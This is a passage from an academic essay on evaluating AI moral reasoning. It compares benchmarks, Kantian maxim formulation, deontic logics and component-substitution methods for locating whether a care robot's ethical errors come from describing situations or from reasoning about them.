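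Stability doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that answered every case with "consider everyone's wellbeing" would be perfectly stable. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on clean cases, but those are the ready-made cases whose value they had questioned in their 2025 paper.

The two results may also be compatible, because the cases were worded differently. In 2025 the team removed loaded language, whereas for MORPH-1K they scored each case using a dictionary of moral words and rejected those that scored too low. Models might be good at ignoring irrelevant details but depend on loaded words to identify the relevant ones. GPT-4o's failure to recognise most duties in sentences without a word like "must" also suggests this. The simpler explanation is that the 2026 models are better. Testing those models on Ethan's case and the other eleven would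 help to decide between these explanations.

### Naming considerations and combining them

*MoReBench*, by Chiu and colleagues (2025), scores identification and reasoning separately. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, each covering one thing that a good analysis should include or avoid. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. A language model checks whether the reasoning that the tested model writes before its answer meets each criterion.

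The criteria for "identifying" ask whether the reasoning mentions the relevant considerations. Those for "logical process" ask whether it explains how the considerations bear on one another and makes reasonable trade-offs. Across 14 models from 2025, the table of results gives averages of 52.7% for identifying and 47.9% for logical process. (The text beside it gives 41.5% for logical process, but the rows of the table do average 47.9%.)

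The models missed nearly half of what they should have identified, which is evidence that the difficulty lies in representation, but all 14 scored even lower on logical process, which is evidence for inference. The gap between the two scores is only 1.4 to 9.5 points, however, and the models rank in nearly the same order on both. This is unsurprising, because an analysis can't weigh a patient's privacy against her safety if it never mentions her privacy. The benchmark must therefore count some failures of identification a second time, as failures of logical process.

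The labels are also debatable. As an example of poor logical process, Chiu and colleagues cite a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify the risk that pupils who rely too much on an AI chess tutor will think less for themselves and then do worse in tournaments. That error could equally be classed as missing a fact about how people learn chess.

Human experts didn't come close to full marks either. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. Two groups argued for opposite conclusions, and their analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A low score may therefore reflect the length of the list as much as the quality of the reasoning.

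In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria for a case. (Lazar also worked on both studies led by Kilov.) On 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89.0% of the content of the human criteria, while its ordinary answers scored 70.9. GPT-5.4's figures were 88.0% and 68.2. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify the relevant considerations but leave many of them out of their ordinary answers.

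The small models' results in the same study make this harder to accept. Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a phone, covered 81.2% of the human criteria, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.4. Either a tiny model identifies moral considerations nearly as well as the largest ones, or the task is too easy. A long list can cover most of what matters even if the model cannot tell what matters most. In the 100 cases that Zhu and Lazar examined for differences, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the human lists by more than two to one. Many of these additions may be good ones, but Dennett's robots also had long lists and still failed at their task.

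In the experiments by Kilov, Chiu, Zhu and their colleagues, the question or the case also shows that there is a moral issue to find. A care robot gets no such hint when a resident pushes her tablet away. High scores for listing considerations on request don't show that a model would identify them unprompted.

### One detail at a time

A model can name a consideration that had no influence on its verdict, or leave out one that did. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, centres on this worry. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The care robot whose two faults cancelled out produced an appropriate output without moral competence.

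Haas and colleagues call one obstacle the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including some that are not moral. A model might respond correctly to each consideration alone but go wrong when several occur together.

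One way to find out what a model's verdict depends on is to change a single detail of the case. The verdict should change if the detail is morally relevant and stay the same otherwise.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material, such as short emotional stories, to the moral cases they gave language models. The additions shifted the models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Shaw and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee the material is irrelevant for every purpose, because people disagree about what is morally irrelevant.

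MORPH-1K includes 30 of these stories, and with them the models still named much the same features. If both findings hold, a distracting story can change a model's verdict while leaving its list of considerations almost intact. The fault would then lie in how the model uses the considerations it has identified, which would support the inference side. It would also confirm the worry about named considerations, since the list would not determine the verdict. However, the two studies used different cases, so this conclusion should not be given much weight until someone collects both lists and verdicts from the same models on the same cases.

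*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds a smaller effect from such additions. It gives models everyday conflicts from Reddit and asks who was to blame. Surface edits made little difference. Verdicts changed more when the story was told from another point of view or the format of the request changed, such as whether the model had to give its verdict before or after its explanation. Most of the changes occurred in cases that were already borderline. The effect of order suggests that written reasoning can influence a verdict that follows it. But a model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have produced it.

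Models can also fail to react when a relevant detail changes. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests whether such agreement survives small changes of wording that greatly change the meaning. An invented example is changing "she hid the knife from her brother" to "she hid the knife for her brother". The paper predicts that people's ratings will change more than the models', and reports notable discrepancies between the two after the rewording. The original agreement may therefore depend a good deal on familiar phrases.

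Human judgment is an imperfect standard here too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies circumstances that psychologists have found to change people's verdicts, including emotional content and how directly the agent acts on the victim. A model that ignored the emotional content might make better judgments, even if they matched people's less closely.

Researchers can also make the change inside the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The method has three steps:

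1. Run the model on both sentences and record what each component computes.
2. Run it on one sentence again, but replace one component's output with the output from the other sentence.
3. Check whether the model's answer moves towards the answer for the other sentence.

If altering a component changes the model's answer, that component carries information that affects the verdict, whatever the model writes in its explanation. Pairs of sentences on neutral subjects, such as the weather in Paris, help to separate moral judgement from ordinary sentence completion. But the component might still respond only to the word "innocent" and not to the lives at stake. Loaded words cause the same problem in the written cases.

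### Can a transformer write the maxim?

Singh's and Olson's Kantian systems needed people to write every maxim. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, could write them instead.

The argument starts from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's objection, which Anscombe also made, that the universal law test doesn't determine which facts belong in a maxim. For example, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence. If the court convicted an innocent person, it is wrong again. Sanwoolu thinks Herman's rules of moral salience lack a firm basis in Kant's texts, and turns instead to practical judgement, the ability to fit general rules to particular cases and revise them. Someone who starts with "I ought always to keep promises" and remembers that she promised Toby $5,000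 under duress will revise her maxim to allow for duress, then test the new maxim.

Machines don't have practical judgement in Kant's sense, but Sanwoolu argues that self-attention does an equivalent job. Self-attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each word contributes to the processing of another. In simplified form, the weight that word i gives to word j is

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

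where s_ij is a score the network has learned to compute, and the sum runs over all the words that word i can draw on. A word is "relevant" to the network if it helps to produce the right text. That can coincide with moral relevance, since a model can hardly continue a story about a fraud without keeping track of who lost money. Nothing in the formula guarantees that it will. The weights are also never exactly zero, so an irrelevant story placed before a case always has some chance to influence the answer.

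The experiments support a modest version of Sanwoolu's claim. The results from MORPH-1K and from Zhu and Lazar suggest that transformers can learn to name most of the considerations people would name. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the public on ready-made cases and worse on cluttered ones, with the same self-attention in both. Self-attention alone is therefore not enough, because any sensitivity a model has to morally relevant facts comes from its training and depends on how the case is worded.

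Sanwoolu's own example shows what is still missing. Gemini was told that Harry baked bread in an inefficient oven, and was asked for his maxim. It answered that Harry would use an inefficient oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and found that this could not be a universal law. "Inefficient" is the only word in the sentence that hints at a fault, and Gemini built the maxim around it. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry could not afford a better oven, and was less sure that this one failed. (Sanwoolu presents Gemini as a system that nobody has aligned with the universal law, and goes on to consider how one might train a model for the task.)

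Gemini can therefore produce several plausible maxims within seconds, which neither Kantian system can do, but it didn't establish which one was Harry's. On O'Neill's account, the right maxim is the one he really acted on, and the sentence about the oven doesn't contain that information. Asking Harry why he used that oven would have been sensible, but only three of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models can recognise when they need more information.

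## What each answer implies for design and evaluation

Nobody has settled whether representation or inference is harder, but a team building a care robot still has to divide its budget between them. The team should spend the money on finding facts if it expects most errors to come from bad descriptions, and on logic and proofs if it expects them to come from bad reasoning. If it thinks the two can't be separated, it needs a way of working that lets a problem with either one lead to changes in the other.

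### Many evidential reasoners and one arbiter

Dennis and Fisher propose a design that suits a team worried about getting the facts right. The robot's ordinary planning system sends its options to an ethical arbiter. Several evidential reasoners then assess each option, each for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. They send their findings to the arbiter as logical statements or numbers, and the arbiter returns its decision to the planner.

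When the resident refuses her epilepsy tablet, the planner might offer three options: remind her again, tell the nurse, or leave. The safety reasoner looks up the drug and reports that leaving risks a seizure. The autonomy reasoner reports that she refused clearly and doesn't sound confused. The privacy reasoner reports that telling the nurse keeps the information within her care team. The arbiter applies the home's norms to these findings and picks telling the nurse.

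Most of the budget would go to the evidential reasoners, because each feature needs its own methods. Programmers would write the arbiter declaratively, stating what follows from what and leaving the order of the steps to the machine. This makes the arbiter easier to read and verify, and they can verify it separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher also include a politeness reasoner, since social norms raise much the same difficulties as ethical ones.

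They concede that the architecture solves none of the challenges they list. It leaves open what counts as a single ethical feature, whether evidence should include a degree of certainty, and whether a reasoner may request new options from the planner. Dividing up the evidence can also leave each reasoner with too little to draw a conclusion. For example, a resident who has missed several doses may be confused, in which case her refusal should perhaps carry less weight. The safety reasoner receives the record of doses and the autonomy reasoner receives the sound of her voice, but neither has enough evidence to draw that conclusion. The arbiter could draw it only if both passed on the details as well as a score. The reasoners will also miss any feature that nobody thought of in advance.

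### A verified reasoner over a chosen logic

A team more worried about inference would choose a logic, write the norms in it and prove as much as possible about the result. "Verified" can mean several things here:

- A faithfulness proof establishes that the encoding matches the logic the designers chose.
- A model finder establishes that the norms are consistent.
- Model checking establishes that the reasoner always follows its stated policy, as it did for the aircraft program ETHAN.

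Benzmüller and colleagues require a faithfulness proof for every logic they encode. They warn that a proof on paper doesn't guarantee a bug-free program, so they recommend benchmark tests as well. They also want tools that explain failures. If a care home's forty norms turn out to be inconsistent, its staff need to know which few conflict.

A team can add such a reasoner to a machine without changing how the machine plans. In the design that Benzmüller and colleagues describe, an AI planner suggests actions and a separate ethical reasoner assesses the critical ones before the machine carries them out. The planner could even be a neural network that nobody can verify. But if the planner never suggests telling the nurse, a reasoner that can only accept or reject suggestions has no good option to accept.

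The proofs don't establish that the input facts are true. If a verified reasoner is given the code for a painkiller, it will correctly prove that the robot should tell nobody, even if the code is wrong. The proofs also don't establish that the norms mean what people intended, as Singh's accidental ban on drinking water showed. The team still has to choose the logic, and that choice determined the verdict in the case of Jones and his neighbours.

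### Letting examples change the logic

LogiKEy, the framework in which Benzmüller and colleagues tested the rules on Peter's data, is the best developed method for a team that doesn't want to fix either part first. It has three layers:

- The bottom layer contains logics, such as system E.
- The middle layer contains ethical theories and laws, written in one of those logics.
- The top layer contains applications, such as a program that governs a smart home.

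Each layer uses the one below it, but problems in a higher layer can lead designers to change a lower one. The designers write every deontic logic inside a single, more expressive logic that existing theorem provers can handle. They can then try a different deontic logic by writing new definitions (system E and its tests take 45 lines), without needing a new prover.

Peter's data gave a small example of this, because a contradiction in one case led the team to replace standard deontic logic. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller gave a larger one when they formalised an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. His argument begins with "I act voluntarily for some purpose", and whether that is true depends on who says it. To represent this, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined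 Carmo and Jones's deontic logic with David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I". They had started from the theory, and it determined which logic they needed. The provers also exposed minor faults in Gewirth's argument.

A care home could use the method like this:

1. List the people, times, exceptions and kinds of duty that the home's norms mention.
2. Choose a logic that can express all of them.
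3. Write the norms in that logic, and check regularly for contradictions and slow proofs.
4. Derive some consequences and show them to the staff.
5. If the staff reject a consequence, change the norms or the logic and repeat.

A rejected consequence doesn't show what to change. If the robot concludes that it should record a dose it never gave, the team could switch to another logic, rewrite the norm or add an exception. The team could also adjust the system until it handles every example correctly, only for it to fail on the next case, so they should hold some cases back for a final check. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate open texture, though experts can use the tools to try out different definitions of a vague word. The three layers also contain no method for turning a camera image into the statement that a resident refused her tablet.

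### Questions of fact from moral principles

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson want machines to learn from observation, but not to base their morals on whatever people happen to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users, some of whom taught it racist remarks. They propose that people supply moral principles, which generate test propositions, and that observation determines whether those propositions are true.

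One of their principles is close to Kant's universal law. It applies to an action plan, C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the action A. The plan passes only if this proposition is true:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them.

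Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install security measures. The proposition that he could still get away with it is therefore false, and the theft is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. They apply the same test to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren whenever this saves time, even without an emergency. If studies showed that motorists would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan would fail the test.

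Another principle requires an agent to respect other people's autonomy by not interfering with their ethical plans. In the example given, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. The principle allows braking, because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind will avoid a crash, even if this is improbable. It rules out driving on, because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape serious injury. The car should therefore brake, which seems right. But the principle depends on what is possible and ignores how likely it is, so it would presumably also require braking if the vehicle behind were a full coach with little chance of stopping.

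This division of labour should make errors easier to locate, since someone can check the principle, the derivation of the test proposition and the factual answer separately. But the factual answers are less certain than they sound, because nobody can observe a town where everyone steals when they can get away with it. Shop owners can only predict what they would do there.

Somebody also has to state the plan correctly. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and the traffic is heavy. Few drivers are in exactly that position, so he could still get away with it if all of them did the same, and the plan passes. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children from day care on time, his real reason is that it's important to be punctual. If every ambulance driver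 acted on that reason, the city would crack down, so the plan fails.

Hooker and Kim therefore require a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons allow. Only someone who knows what the driver would do on other days can use this requirement to rule out the narrow version. For machines, they treat the programmer as the agent, so even engineers who know which rule a robot follows may not know why the programmer wrote it.

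### An input parser for maxims

Singh hopes to automate this step. In the planned "ethics engine", an input parser would turn a situation into a maxim, the Kantian test would evaluate the maxim, and an output parser would turn the verdict into an instruction. Singh has built only the test and says that translating real situations into logic is an open problem.

In Singh's example, a drone has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory when shrapnel would probably hurt civilians in the hospital next door. The parser should produce a maxim about bombing a factory next to a hospital, during a war, in order to end the war soon, but even this maxim leaves out the people in the hospital. Singh suggests that future parsers might use rules of thumb about "moral closeness" or learn from examples.

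Another of Singh's examples shows that the test's result can depend on how the parser words the maxim. Some critics of Kant worry that a man's maxim of marrying a man to spend his life with him would fail the test, because there would be no children if every man did it. Kantians often reply that his maxim is really to marry the man he loves, which passes. According to Singh, formulating the maxim this way requires knowing that people generally marry for love.

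A language model could draft such maxims today, as Gemini did for Harry and his inefficient oven, but the parser would have to choose between the drafts. If engineers trained the parser to prefer maxims that lead to the accepted verdict, the parser would be making the moral judgement and the Kantian test would be a formality. The same would happen if the parser could reword a maxim until it passed. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) examines a similar risk in a program that allocates investments. The program can redraw rejected forecasts up to three times, which makes a pass weaker evidence that a forecast is good. A parser should therefore commit to one maxim before the test begins.

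### Why verdict accuracy cannot locate an error

The team will probably begin by counting correct verdicts, whichever machine it builds. Suppose the machine gets 60% of its cases right. It might describe cases badly and reason well, or the reverse, and these problems need completely different repairs. The score also doesn't show how many mistakes the machine made, because a mistake in description and a mistake in reasoning can cancel out and produce a correct verdict.

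The choice of test cases can also hide a fault. Dennis and Fisher expect at most one ethical feature to be at stake in most everyday situations. If so, a sample of ordinary evenings in a care home would contain few conflicts, and a robot that handles conflicts badly could still score well. Alzahrani found a similar problem in the investment program, where bypassing the component that checks the forecasts made no visible difference to the results, so no one could tell from them whether the check was working.

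### Replacing one part at a time

Component substitution gives the team better information. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used it on a program that writes captions for photographs. One component detects objects and activities, another writes possible captions, and a third picks the best. Crowdworkers judged only 57.8% of 1,000 captions satisfactory. They then corrected the output of individual components, and the researchers ran the rest of the program on the corrected output and had people rate the new captions. Correcting the detection component brought an improvement of 18%, correcting the writing component 3%, and correcting the picking component 27%. The designers had wrongly expected better detection to help more than better picking.

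For the care robot, people would write correct descriptions of the test cases and give them to the robot's own reasoner. To test correct inference, a person would work out each verdict from the robot's description and the home's norms. This person must not see the original scene, or they may fill gaps in the description without noticing. In an invented example, the team gets these results:

| | Machine inference | Correct inference |
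|---|---|---|
| Machine description | 60% | 65% |
| Correct description | 85% | 95% |

The credit for the improvement depends on which part the team repairs first:

- If it starts with the descriptions, they add 25 points (60 to 85) and inference then adds 10 (85 to 95).
- If it starts with inference, that adds 5 points (60 to 65) and the descriptions then add 30 (65 to 95).

Averaged over both orders, description accounts for (25 + 30) / 2 = 27.5 points and inference for (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5, which together make up the whole gain of 35 points. The last 5 points remain when both parts are correct, so they reflect disputed norms or labels. Perhaps the labellers thought that a resident may refuse an essential tablet in private, while the home's norms require the robot to report it.

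These averages attribute more of the error to representation than to inference, but they don't show what to fix once the descriptions are correct. At that point 15 points of error remain, and inference accounts for 10 of them. A team that kept improving its descriptions because representation averaged 27.5 points would be working on the wrong part. The robot is unlikely to produce descriptions as good as the hand-made ones soon, so the team could expect better descriptions alone to reduce the error by at most 25 points.

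Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to language-model agents by swapping modules, such as planning and reflection, in every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components and finds that planning lowers accuracy on average. On 100 arithmetic problems, the best combination used three components and scored 43%, while using all five scored 24%. A team therefore shouldn't assume that adding a module, even an ethical one, will improve its robot.

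The averages also depend on where the team draws the line between the two parts. So far, "dangerous to skip" has belonged to the description. If the team instead allows only the drug's name and data sheet there, the reasoner has to work out the danger. The robot hasn't changed, so it still scores 60% unaided and 95% with everything corrected. But correct descriptions alone might bring it to only 70%, and correct inference alone to 78%. Description would then account for 13.5 points and inference for 21.5. Comparing the two sets of figures would help test the view that representation and inference are inseparable. If they hardly differed in real systems, that would count against the view.

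When repairing one component doesn't change a system's results, it is hard to tell why. Alzahrani gave the investment program perfect information about whether its simulated market was booming, stagnant or in crisis, and its results didn't detectably improve. The next component passed on only 29% of the difference in expected returns between booms and crises, so it could have masked any benefit. Alzahrani records such results as "unresolved". Similarly, a complete description will make no difference to a care robot that always stops at the first norm it finds.

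Information can also look worthless when too few actions are available. Perfect information had no clear value to a simulated investor who could only switch between two portfolios, but it was clearly valuable when the investor could choose a different portfolio for each state of the market. A test that lets the care robot only tell the nurse or stay silent may show no benefit from knowing that the resident would take her tablet after dinner. Knowing this would help if the robot could also come back later.

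Correcting one component's output can make the final result worse. In one photograph that Nushi and colleagues studied, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people corrected the list, the captioning program gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote a caption about a person instead. This method of repair also requires components whose inputs and outputs people can read, which a single neural network lacks.

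### When a hand-made description contains the verdict

The 85% in the example is only informative if the people who wrote the descriptions kept their moral judgements out of them. If they wrote "the nurse deceived the resident", the thick term "deceived" already contains most of the moral judgement that the reasoner was supposed to infer, so it would be a mistake to attribute the success to description rather than inference.

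Numbers can have the same effect. Hooker and Kim discuss a case from Anderson and Anderson in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. Each option has a score for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying an overseer gets (0, 1, −2), and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2). If a machine added the scores, it would get −1 for notifying and 1 for not notifying. If the autonomy scores were −1 and 1 instead, the options would tie. The Andersons' program learns a principle from cases rather than just adding scores, but whoever sets the scores still does much of the weighing.

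The team can restrict the vocabulary of its descriptions:

1. Before it collects any cases, it lists the kinds of statement it will allow, such as who was present, what they said and did, the time, and the name of the drug. It excludes thick terms and words like "must" and "should".
2. The describers fill in the same form for every case, so that including a fact doesn't signal that it matters. (The ready-made cases that Kilov and colleagues criticised give this signal constantly.)
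3. The describers see neither the norms nor the expected verdict.
4. The team uses each description twice, once with the home's norms and once with invented norms that reverse the correct verdict.

The description "the nurse said 'here's your usual pill' without mentioning the new dose" works equally well for a home that forbids such omissions and for one that permits them to avoid distress. "Deceived" would be awkward in the permissive home. If the robot gives the same verdict under both sets of norms, it is probably responding to the wording or to its own habits rather than the norms.

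A strict vocabulary leaves more work to the reasoner, which then needs rules for when an omission counts as deceit. For some norms, such as "treat residents with respect", nobody may be able to write such rules. The team should leave those cases out of the comparison and count them separately, because representation and inference are hardest to separate in them.

### Five tests

Component substitution locates errors within a set of cases, but the team still has to choose cases that could reveal the errors it suspects. Each position calls for its own:

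| Test | Change to the case | Correct response | Position that needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded case | "Refuses" becomes "shakes her head and pushes the cup away" | Same verdict | Representation, or inseparability if a loaded word changes |
| Irrelevant detail | The description adds that the tablets are blue | Same verdict | Representation |
| Missing fact | The description leaves out what the drug treats | Look it up or ask | Representation |
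| Violated duty | The robot has already missed the dose | Record no dose and tell the nurse | Inference |
| Conflicting norms | The home must tell relatives about refusals but must not share medical details | Apply the home's ranking or report the conflict | Inference |

Someone who thinks the two parts are inseparable would run all five under at least two ways of dividing facts from norms, and would expect the errors to move from one part to the other.

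Tests that reword a case or add irrelevant details have a practical advantage, because they require people to agree only that the change shouldn't matter, even if they disagree about the verdict. Kilov and colleagues chose this kind of test partly because using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity assumes that the grader already has that sensitivity. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* likewise proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, without comparing models to people.

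A model that changes its verdict after a rewording may have understood the facts both times but applied different norms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the problem of pluralism, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Stating the norms in the prompt helps rule out a switch in norms as the reason for the changed verdict.

The test of missing facts should give a system credit for asking questions. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. People may smoke in their own homes, but they should know the risks. The robot should therefore find out whether the owner knows them and, if she does, leave her alone. A test could leave out whether she knows the risks and supply that fact when the robot asks. The robot would fail if it lectured her without asking, or if it asked again every evening.

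When testing how the system handles violated duties, the team should also ask about acts that no norm mentions. A single question of this kind, about killing Mary, exposed the fault in standard deontic logic. The questions should include harmless acts, such as drinking water, because none of Singh's eight tests required the system to permit anything.

The team needs to decide beforehand whether its logic allows norms to conflict. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that O(p) and O(¬p) can both hold in a logic that accommodates conflicts, whereas O(p) and ¬O(p) contradict each other. A robot that reports two opposing duties may therefore be working as its designers intended. But reporting a conflict is also an easy way to avoid a decision, so the test should include cases where one norm clearly overrides the other, such as the care home's rule of silence when skipping a tablet would be dangerous.
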